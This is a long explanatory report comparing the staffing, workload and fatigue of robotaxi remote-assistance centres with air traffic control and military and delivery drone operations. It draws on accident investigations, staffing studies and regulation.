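If a sector or an airport can't take the expected traffic, traffic managers slow the flow towards it. They can increase the spacing between aircraft, reroute some of them, or run a ground delay programme. The programme gives flights later take-off times so that they wait at their departure airports instead of circling in the air, where they would still need a controller's attention.

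### A sector near its limit

The average number of aircraft in a sector is the number entering per hour multiplied by the crossing time in hours, the same calculation that gives a remote centre's offered load. If 90 aircraft enter each hour and each takes nine minutes to cross, the sector holds 13.5 on average, below the 2014 limit of 15.

A storm is due at 4 p.m. Pilots will ask to fly round the clouds, so traffic managers lower the sector's limit from 15 aircraft at a time to 12. By 2 p.m. the forecast shows the sector above its limit from 4 until 6. To keep the number just below 12, the managers can let in about 78 aircraft an hour and have to delay the other 12.

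By 6 p.m., 24 flights are being held back, the last by about 18 minutes. If the limit then returns to 15 and demand eases to 80 flights an hour, the backlog clears in about 80 minutes. The San Francisco blackout produced the same kind of backlog, except that the cars waited at junctions.

The managers could also split the sector if a second controller is free. Splitting it by altitude would halve the number of aircraft each controller receives. Splitting it across the route would help much less, because every aircraft would pass through both halves, so each controller would still receive 90 an hour. Under the 2014 table, each half would be limited to only seven or eight aircraft, even in good weather.

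### Why the number of aircraft is a poor guide

Eight aircraft form 28 pairs that could come too close to each other, and 12 form 66. Most pairs never get near each other, so a controller's workload depends on how many routes cross, how many aircraft are climbing or descending, and how much their speeds differ. Parimal Kopardekar and Sherri Magyarits (2003) combined measures of this kind and found that they predicted controllers' ratings of complexity better than the number of aircraft alone.

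The official limits drew the same criticism. Afshar (2016) reports complaints that the calculation was too simplistic, so some limits did not mark the point at which a sector became overloaded. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* replaced the flight-time table with a workload-based model developed with the research organisation MITRE. The current version, *Monitor Alert Parameter*, also allows staff to change the limit from hour to hour for storms, turbulence or failed navigation aids. A law that fixes the number of robotaxis per operator resembles the old table but is simpler, because the table took flight time into account.

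Controllers also make mistakes in light traffic. Paul Stager and Donald Hameluck (1990) reviewed about 300 official inquiries into Canadian controllers' errors and found that most had happened under low or moderate workload. Controllers spend most of their time in light or moderate traffic, so busy hours could still be more dangerous. If, for illustration, 70 per cent of errors happened in the 85 per cent of hours that were not busy, the error rate in busy hours would be more than twice as high. But a remote operations centre with the same pattern that took precautions only in busy hours would do nothing to prevent most of its errors.

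### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late on the evening of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled the airspace from Zurich. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation published its findings in 2004.

Two controllers were on night duty, and one had gone to rest, as was usual when traffic was light. The other covered two workstations and was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen. Maintenance work had switched off the visual collision warning on his radar display and disrupted the telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to ring him but could not get through.

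Less than a minute before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The onboard collision-avoidance systems then instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

The investigators concluded that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the advice of their onboard collision-avoidance system. They found the international rules on such systems incomplete and partly contradictory. They also found that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested, and had not ensured that every open workstation was continuously staffed.

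### Washington, 29 January 2025

A US Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. One controller was talking to both aircraft. The tower has separate positions for helicopters and aeroplanes, but staff had combined them at 3:40 p.m., just over five hours before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

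Soper (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the Board, shows how the tower's rule on this had softened, from "must be open" in 2016 to "must normally be decombined" in 2023 and "should normally be decombined" in 2024. On the day of the accident, the two positions were separate for less than an hour and a half.

The supervisor on duty told investigators that the tower had enough people that evening to separate the combined control positions. Three certified controllers and a trainee were on a break. He felt that conditions did not call for separating the positions, and recalled the tower working "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the crash. Radar and radio records show more traffic than that.

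| Time before the collision | Aircraft on the controller's frequencies | Of which helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

In the last three minutes before the midair collision of PAT25 and Flight 5342, the controller's radio calls rose from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7. In the final two minutes he was speaking or listening to pilots 60 per cent of the time. He rated the complexity of the traffic at 3 or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, his assistant rated it at 4, and the supervisor rated it at 2. The supervisor had been working in that position for nearly two and a half hours. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the Board, concluded that this had probably made the supervisor less alert. The union agreement requires relief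 periods for controllers, but not for supervisors.

An automatic alarm warned the controller 26 seconds before the collision. Such alarms were common at this airport and did not indicate how serious a conflict was. Wilson raised the concern that controllers had become desensitised to them.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes the collision first to the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review that route. It also cites the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so. It lists the tower team's loss of situation awareness and degraded performance as a further cause, which it attributes to the high workload of the combined positions and the lack of any process for assessing risk in real time.

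The Board recommended limiting how long supervisors may stay on position and giving them a tool to help them judge risk. It also recommended that staff log the reason whenever they combine another position with the one that handles take-offs and landings.

### Too few controllers

The United States has been short of controllers for years. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that 20 of the FAA's 26 most critical facilities had fewer than 85 per cent of the staff they needed. A 2025 report by the National Academies found that from 2013 to 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers it needed according to its own models. Overtime spending roughly quadrupled from 2013 to 2024, when it exceeded $200 million. The Government Accountability Office counted about 13,200 controllers in September 2025, 6 per cent fewer than ten years earlier, although the number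 of flights had grown by about 10 per cent.

The number of certified controllers at the Washington tower fell after the accident. According to the NTSB, the tower had 28 in January 2025, its full authorised number, and 25 of them were available to work. A year later it had 25 of an authorised 30, and only 20 were available.

Pay may have contributed. In 2018 the FAA moved the tower down one grade after it changed how it counted traffic. Soper found that the grade seemed to be based on the count, with too little regard for the complexity of the airspace, and that the lower grade made it harder to recruit and keep experienced people. So a poor measure of workload affected staffing as well as traffic limits.

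Hiring can't close a gap like this quickly. The controller on duty at the time of the collision had joined the FAA in 2016 and moved to the Washington tower in October 2022, then took 19 months to qualify for its helicopter and main runway positions. By comparison, Motional trains its remote operators in about 60 days.

When too few controllers come to work, the FAA cuts traffic. In November 2025, during a federal government shutdown in which controllers went unpaid and many stayed away, it ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports by 4 per cent, and then by 6 per cent.

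### Rest rules

The FAA appointed three sleep and fatigue scientists to study controllers' schedules after a series of near misses in 2023. In their April 2024 report, they criticised schedules that fit two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a night shift into five days. A controller on such a schedule might finish a morning shift at 2 p.m. and start a night shift at 10 p.m. the same day.

The FAA announced that controllers would have at least ten hours off between shifts and 12 before a night shift. Their union objected that it had not been consulted. In July 2024 the two sides agreed on ten hours between shifts, 12 hours before and after a night shift, and limits on consecutive overtime assignments, starting with the 2025 schedules. Longer rest periods make the staff shortage harder to manage because fewer controllers are available for each shift.

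These limits cover the time between shifts. In January 2026, the NTSB identified a separate gap, the lack of any limit on a supervisor's time on position.

### One controller, several airports

Some small airports no longer need a controller on site, because cameras send a view of the runway to a controller in a distant centre. Sweden opened the first such service in 2015, at Örnsköldsvik. In trials in 2016, a single controller in Dublin handled two airports, Cork and Shannon, at the same time, and Ireland's aviation authority concluded that this was workable when traffic was light.

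Having one controller cover two airports suits those with long gaps between flights, where staff would otherwise be idle. When both airports need attention at once, the centre needs a second controller who can take over one of them, so the staff time saved depends on how often this happens and how quickly the second controller can get to a desk. New robotaxi services in two small cities could share operators in the same way, and overlaps would be easier to handle because the second car can usually wait.

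### A control system for driverless cars

*Beyond safety drivers: Applying air traffic control principles to support the deployment of driverless vehicles* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a nationwide support system modelled on air traffic control. Local, regional and national centres would share the work, passing oversight of each vehicle from one centre to another as it travelled. A private company could run the system under a federal contract, much as a private non-profit company runs air traffic control in Canada. Operators would need a licence, with standards based on research into accuracy, workload and fatigue.

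The alternative is for each company to run its own centre, as companies do now. Hampshire and colleagues expect that these separate systems would be unable to communicate with one another and would need more staff because each is smaller. They estimate that the New York area would need 103 operators at the busiest hour if a tenth of its traffic were driverless. By the same formula, four companies that each had a quarter of that driverless traffic would need about 136 operators in total.

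A shared centre would achieve this saving only if any operator could help any company's cars. Each company has its own software and screens, and operators certified for only one or two companies' systems would again form separate pools.

The paper also claims that one remote operator could replace 14,840 drivers, but its city figures imply fewer. New York's 103 operators would support about 9.4 billion driverless miles a year, or 91 million each, about as many as 6,700 average American drivers cover. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about 5.7 people, so each employee would replace about 1,200 drivers. Even this assumes one request for help every 11,000 miles, whereas Cruise said in 2023 that its cars needed help every four to five miles.

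Hampshire and colleagues also want operators to help prevent crashes. They cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its sensors detected her six seconds before impact, but the software did not determine that it had to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before. They argue that a remote system could have used the 4.7 seconds in between. They base this on laboratory work in which groups of people responded in under 0.3 seconds, and acknowledge that nobody has scaled it up to real roads. Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car and does not design its requests to help with it.

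Markey had likened remote operators to aircraft dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights and follow them from the ground. In Waymo's reply, its operations head Ryan McNamara, a former US Navy fighter pilot, objects that dispatchers monitor a flight, its weather and its mechanical condition for the whole journey, while his operators answer a question and move on to another car. Interiano, however, writes that Aurora's operators advise its trucks as ordinary dispatchers advise human truck drivers.

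McNamara is right about the operators. But Waymo also has staff who decide how many cars are on the road, and in December 2025 they decided to withdraw the cars from a city without power. Air traffic managers do this kind of work, and most of what a road fleet can learn from aviation applies to the people who run the shift.

### What a road fleet can copy

A fleet manager can limit the number of vehicles in service and lower the limit when conditions worsen. In the example fleet, 20 operators handle 1,000 requests an hour from 1,000 vehicles, with a mean wait of 6 seconds. If heavy rain is likely to raise each vehicle's requests by half, the same operators can support about 670 vehicles at that wait. The manager would have to bring in the other 330 before the rain, and so must decide early, as managers do for an air traffic sector. The limit should also depend on how many operators are working.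 With only 15 operators, the fleet could run about 720 vehicles in normal weather.

Forecasts help with storms, concerts and planned road closures. They don't help with a power cut, which gives no notice.

The period over which a limit applies matters too. The FAA restricts scheduled flights at the Washington airport to 67 an hour. Soper reports that some airlines bunched their flights into the first and last half-hours of a two-hour block, so take-offs and landings sometimes reached 80 or more in an hour. The Board wants the limit to apply to each half-hour. A robotaxi company that limited only the average number of vehicles it runs over a day would have the same problem when bars close on a Saturday night.

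Handover rules would help with the few cases that last longer than a single request for help. The response to a crash may outlast a shift, or a centre may lose power while its operators are helping cars. In air traffic control, the first controller stays responsible until the next one accepts the aircraft. A remote centre could apply the same rule to every open incident and keep a list of incidents that nobody has accepted.

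A centre could also log each time one person takes on two jobs. If the same team answers requests from cars and calls from the police, it has combined two positions, and a supervisor should have to record why.

Controllers' rest rules can apply to remote operations almost unchanged, because tired people make mistakes in both jobs. California's rules contain no fatigue requirement for remote assistants. The 10 and 12 hours off that controllers get would be a reasonable starting point, and the rules should also include breaks for supervisors.

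Night staffing needs particular care, because the queueing formula can make one operator look sufficient. If two operators receive 30 one-minute requests an hour, the mean wait is 4 seconds when both are working and a minute when one is asleep. An operator sleeping on shift does no harm on most nights, so managers may come to tolerate it, as Skyguide's did.

Aviation has long collected reports of mistakes and near misses, but the FAA has not always acted on them. After a near miss in 2013 at the same place as the 2025 collision, tower staff formed a working group that proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, and the FAA did not act on the proposal. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that safety data already showed repeated close encounters near the airport, which the FAA did not analyse sufficiently. The Board now wants a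 public database of such encounters. A similar database for driverless fleets would cover wrong answers and long waits in remote assistance at every company, and a regulator would have to respond to the patterns it found.

### Where the comparison fails

An airliner has to keep moving until it lands, so a controller with too many aircraft can't leave some of them waiting until later. This is partly why air traffic control limits the number of aircraft in each sector, and the limits have to take effect before the traffic arrives. A remote centre can run with less spare capacity than a control tower because its cars can stop and wait for a minute, as long as they don't stop somewhere harmful, such as in front of an ambulance.

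Air traffic controllers watch continuously and are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so every additional aircraft adds to their work. A limit on vehicles per operator therefore makes sense when remote operators monitor vehicles continuously. A centre that answers requests should instead limit the expected number of requests and the time they take.

Dividing work into sectors, as air traffic control does, would have little benefit in a centre that responds to requests from vehicles. Sectors make it clear who is responsible for each aircraft, and they let controllers build up local knowledge, which may be why controllers take so long to qualify. But if a centre divided its operators by district, vehicles would wait longer for help than if all the operators shared the requests. No particular operator is responsible for a Waymo car between requests, so the regional handovers that Hampshire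 and colleagues propose would add work without a clear benefit. Handovers would become useful if regulators required continuous monitoring, or for a truck whose operator had to follow it across several states.

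## Lessons from drone operations

Drones resemble driverless cars more closely than airliners do, because nobody is on board. The US Air Force has flown them from distant control rooms for more than two decades, and its doctors and psychologists have studied the crews since the mid-2000s. Delivery companies began flying drones later, and they let one person supervise many aircraft.

### Twenty people for one aircraft

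The US Government Accountability Office's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) describes how the Air Force operates the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed surveillance drone. A pilot flies it and a sensor operator controls its cameras. One crew, near the runway overseas, handles take-off and landing, and another, at a base in the United States, flies the rest of the mission.

The Air Force measures drone operations in combat lines, each of which keeps one aircraft over a region almost continuously. In November 2015 it set a minimum of ten crews per line, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Air Force* (2014). With two people per crew, that is 20 people for one line, not counting mechanics and intelligence analysts.

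At the 5.7 people per desk estimated earlier for Waymo, two seats would need only about 11 people. Air Force crews have more to do away from the controls, such as training, briefings and paperwork. GAO found that a 2008 staffing ratio was too low because it left out some of these tasks.

### A tired squadron

*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) describes tests in spring 2005 of 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff who were flying the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, over Iraq and Afghanistan from a base in Nevada. Nearly 55 per cent had symptoms that might qualify as shift work sleep disorder. Reaction times lengthened by 11 per cent over a shift, about as much as they did for the petrochemical control-room operators on 12-hour day shifts. In a simulated manoeuvre, pilots' errors in holding airspeed nearly tripled by the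 end of a shift, while altitude errors fell slightly.

Everyone in the study was within the Air Force's limits on flying hours, and those who had flown more hours were no more tired. A limit on hours at the controls would therefore not have protected them from fatigue. California applies such a limit to remote drivers of heavy trucks, but the limit doesn't cover how often their shifts rotate.

The squadron then switched from weekly to monthly shift rotation, with three days off after every six shifts. A year later, *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) found 66 pilots and sensor operators just as tired. Nearly half scored above the level at which sleepiness is likely to affect job performance, and about 40 per cent rated their chance of falling asleep during a boring spell at the controls as moderate or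 high. The respondents were volunteers from one squadron reporting their own fatigue, and exhausted people may have been more willing to answer.

Tvaryanas and colleagues also ran four schedules through a computer model of sleep and performance, and none did better than the squadron's existing one. Permanent night shifts did equally well, but only if people kept the same hours on days off. Only a quarter of the crew said they often did so.

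They blamed understaffing. The squadron had 6.8 crews per control station, while the Air Force's own requirement was 12. If nobody were ever absent, 6.8 crews would each spend about 25 hours a week at the controls. The estimate for Waymo implies more than 29 hours a week at the desk. Waymo's operators probably have fewer other duties, so the comparison doesn't prove that they are overworked, but it suggests that a manager can't judge fatigue from desk hours alone.

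### Combat or the timetable

Drone crews watch people die, sometimes because of their own actions, and robotaxi operators rarely do. Drone crews' health problems are therefore relevant to a road fleet only to the extent that shifts and short staffing cause them.

The Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine surveyed more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the share who reported high operational stress. The Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, is unarmed.

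| Aircraft | Pilots | Sensor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and Reaper (armed) | 46% | 41% |
| Global Hawk (unarmed) | 44% | 48% |

Crews of the armed aircraft named long hours, frequent shift changes, too few staff and the monotony of watching sensor feeds as the main causes of this stress. Wayne Chappelle, an Air Force psychologist, told Khan (2011), in *As Drone Use Surges, Pilots Report High Stress Levels*, "There's just not enough people." These crews did not report much more stress than other crews, which suggests that killing was not its main source.

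*Facets of Occupational Burnout Among U.S. Air Force Active Duty* (Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, 2011) found that the stressors drone operators named most often included long hours, changing shifts, remote bases and uncomfortable workstations, according to GAO's summary.

Combat itself also harms some drone operators. In a 2014 study by Chappelle and colleagues, 4.3 per cent of 1,084 drone operators reported symptoms that matched post-traumatic stress disorder. That is below the 10 to 18 per cent they cite for troops returning from deployment, but it still amounts to about 47 people. GAO held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. In 13 of the groups, participants said that witnessing or causing violence had affected them, and in 12 they said it was hard to get enough sleep. GAO counted the groups in which a complaint came up, not the individuals who shared it.

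Staff in a remote operations centre will therefore face the same scheduling strain as drone crews, but little of the strain of combat. Incident responders will still see crashes. In ten of GAO's groups, participants said that some crew members hadn't understood at first that the job involved killing. A robotaxi company can tell applicants for its incident team that they may have to watch an injured child through a camera.

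### How a shortage feeds itself

By September 2019 the Air Force had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 funded drone posts, a gap of 20 per cent. The gap for sensor operators was 28 per cent. Private contractors were offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year.

Special pay, and later bonuses, helped the Air Force keep sensor operators. The share who re-enlisted at the end of their first term rose from 42 per cent in the 2017 fiscal year to 64 per cent by May 2019. The staffing gap still widened, because the number of posts grew faster than the number of people.

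Training suffered as well. The Air Force had filled only 58 per cent of sensor-operator instructor posts at the main training base. It had calculated the number of posts from a 49-day course that had since grown to 83 days. If the need for instructors grows in proportion to course length, the base needed about 70 per cent more posts. Commanders responded by suspending about 15 per cent of the training. A training official told GAO that each departure leaves fewer people to fly missions and to teach, so the remaining instructors work harder and may leave too.

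Waymo wants to quintuple its fleet and depends on experienced staff to supervise recruits. If it takes them off live work to do this, waits will get longer just as demand rises.

Short staffing also discourages crews from reporting fatigue honestly. Air Force crew members must not fly without enough rest and have to report a lack of rest themselves, but health officials at one base told GAO that crew members often misreport it. Participants in one group said they didn't want their colleagues to have to take over their flights. Waymo's operators may feel the same pressure on a small night crew.

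### One pilot, four Predators

In the mid-2000s the Air Force tried to use fewer pilots with a control station that let one pilot fly up to four Predators. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people at the controls instead of eight.

The US Air Force tried having one pilot fly several drones at once. This worked while the aircraft were cruising or circling. When one of them was about to fire a weapon or ran into bad weather, it needed the pilot's full attention, and another pilot had to take over the rest. Squadrons therefore still needed spare pilots, and the Air Force gave up the practice within a few years.

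If one pilot controls four aircraft, and each needs undivided attention a tenth of the time, independently of the others, at least one will need it 34 per cent of the time. During those periods the other three have no pilot unless somebody steps in. Sharing spare pilots among several stations would reduce the number needed, but crises in the same battle or storm tend to happen together.

The crews also couldn't reduce their workload, because a Predator over a battle couldn't pause while its pilot dealt with another aircraft.

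### Too many missiles, too little to do

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested how many vehicles a person can supervise when the vehicles fly themselves. They had 42 US Navy personnel oversee 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did markedly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar drop among air traffic controllers who handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

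Research on drone operations found that performance fell once operators were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The example centre with 20 operators and 1,000 vehicles has an occupancy of 83 per cent. Bringing it below 70 per cent would take 24 operators, which adds 12 cents per vehicle-hour at the $30 hourly wage assumed earlier. The extra four people would cut the mean wait from 6 seconds to under one, which hardly matters to a car at the kerb, so the reason to hire them would be to get better answers from operators.

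The 70 per cent threshold may not apply exactly to remote operations centres, because the Navy participants stayed responsible for all their missiles, whereas a Waymo operator can forget each request after finishing it. But a company that plans its staffing only from waiting times cannot tell whether its operators are too busy to think clearly. It could find out by measuring error rates at different levels of occupancy.

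Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) then examined the waiting time she had added to the fan-out formula. Including it cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to two-thirds. The largest part of the delay arose because operators had lost track of a vehicle and hadn't noticed that it needed them. This delay largely disappears if vehicles reliably call for help.

Boredom is a problem on quiet missions. In Thompson and colleagues' study, 92 per cent of the Predator pilots rated their boredom as moderate or worse, compared with 62 per cent of the sensor operators. People who found the work more boring also reacted more slowly, but they were already slower before the shift began, so tiredness may explain both the boredom and the slow reactions.

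In a laboratory study by Cummings and colleagues (2013), volunteers supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time on average. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for nearly a third of it but scored only 1 per cent lower, because he looked back at the screen at regular intervals.

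This counts against treating every lapse of attention at a quiet desk as misconduct. A phone ban removes one distraction, but a bored person can still daydream. A centre could instead build regular checks into the work, for example by sending a recorded test request after ten minutes without a real one. The experiment is weak evidence about emergencies, however, since the simulated vehicles mostly needed routine decisions and nobody could get hurt.

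### How delivery drones reached higher ratios

The FAA's rule for small commercial drones, in force since 2016, forbids a pilot to fly more than one at a time and requires the pilot to keep it in sight. The agency can waive both limits, and light shows have used such waivers to fly hundreds of drones with one pilot. The drones follow a programmed route above an area that the organisers have cleared of people, so a failed drone won't fall on anyone.

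Deliveries are harder because the drones fly over people's homes. The small-drone rule doesn't allow waivers to carry other people's goods for payment beyond the remote pilot's sight. Delivery companies therefore need an air carrier certificate, as small airlines do, plus exemptions from rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board.

The FAA approved drone delivery in steps. It gave Wing, Alphabet's drone company, a certificate limited to a single pilot in April 2019 and a standard one that October. In September 2023 it allowed Zipline, which had spent seven years delivering medical supplies in Rwanda, to fly beyond the pilot's sight without observers on the ground. Wing got similar permission that December. Removing the observers mattered more than raising the number of drones per pilot, since a pilot flying 20 drones with an observer under each one still needs 20 observers.

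The FAA decides company by company how many drones one pilot may supervise. According to press accounts, Wing's American limit is 32. By the earlier estimate, Waymo had between 17 and 23 cars on the road per operator in February, so the two services' ratios are fairly similar. But 32 is a legal maximum, and Wing's pilots might usually supervise fewer.

Both companies' drones handle many failures without a pilot. Zipline's fixed-wing aircraft listen for other aircraft through microphones, steer away from them, and come down under a parachute if something vital breaks. A drone's battery limits how long it can wait in the air for advice, so engineers have to decide in advance what it will do if nobody answers. Waymo's cars could wait at a junction for a reply during the San Francisco blackout, and some did.

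In the United States, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025 to replace these individual exemptions. The rule would replace the pilot with a "flight coordinator", who oversees automated flights and steps in when necessary, and would make a company supervisor responsible for the whole operation. It sets no national number of drones per coordinator. Delivery companies with a simpler permit could have at most 100 drones active, while larger fleets would need a certificate and face closer oversight.

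An executive order had called for a final rule by 1 February 2026. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay to a government shutdown and further questions about technology for tracking and detecting aircraft. The FAA reopened comments on how drones should detect other aircraft and which should give way (Crowell & Moring, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, 2026). AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and that the law gives the FAA until 7 December to issue it. A Transportation Department official has said the final version will closely resemble the proposal.

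The FAA's late questions were about how aircraft avoid one another, and none were about how many aircraft one person can watch. Putting collision avoidance first makes sense for road fleets too, because a vehicle that needs remote help to avoid a collision shouldn't share its operator with 30 others.

### From low airspace to the street

Road regulators could copy the way the FAA raised its limits, by starting with a strict limit on vehicles per operator and raising it in steps. Before each step, they should check what the company's vehicles do without remote help. The most informative test would be to cut the connection, or leave requests unanswered, and record where each vehicle stops. Regulators should raise the limit if the vehicles pull over to the kerb on their own, but not if they stop in the traffic lane, however rarely they request help.

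A company also needs a rule for reducing the workload when its operators are overloaded, with a trigger set in advance. The Predator pilots handed over their other aircraft, and a delivery company can stop launching drones. A robotaxi company could stop accepting trips and park its empty cars when the queue passes a set length. In the earlier blackout example, requests doubled to 33 a minute and the 20 operators could answer only 20 a minute. If the company parked 40 per cent of its cars within five minutes, and those cars sent no more requests, the queue would stop growing at about 67 vehicles.

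Such a rule is easier to follow with drones than with robotaxis. Wing's drones fly up to six miles at about 65 mph, so they need less than six minutes to reach the customer and about as long to return. Fifteen minutes after the last launch, few are still in the air. Robotaxis have to finish their trips or find parking spaces on streets that may already be jammed.

Drone and car failures also cause different kinds of harm. A drone that comes down in a garden can injure somebody, but it won't hold up an ambulance or leave a passenger who needs calming. A car that makes what its software treats as a safe stop may block a whole street. Drones also meet few obstacles above the rooftops, while cars pass parked vans, roadworks, children and police officers on almost every trip. Any of these can raise a question that only a person can answer, so a road fleet will probably send operators more requests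 per vehicle than a drone fleet with equally good software.

Airspace becomes more complex as delivery traffic grows, and in the crowded airspace that Wang and colleagues simulated, the drone was harder to monitor than the car. Drone companies can reduce this problem by sharing flight plans, as Wing and Zipline began to do near Dallas in 2024. Robotaxi companies could share road closures in the same way, but pedestrians and cyclists don't file plans, so robotaxis will still have to respond to most of what happens on the street without advance notice.
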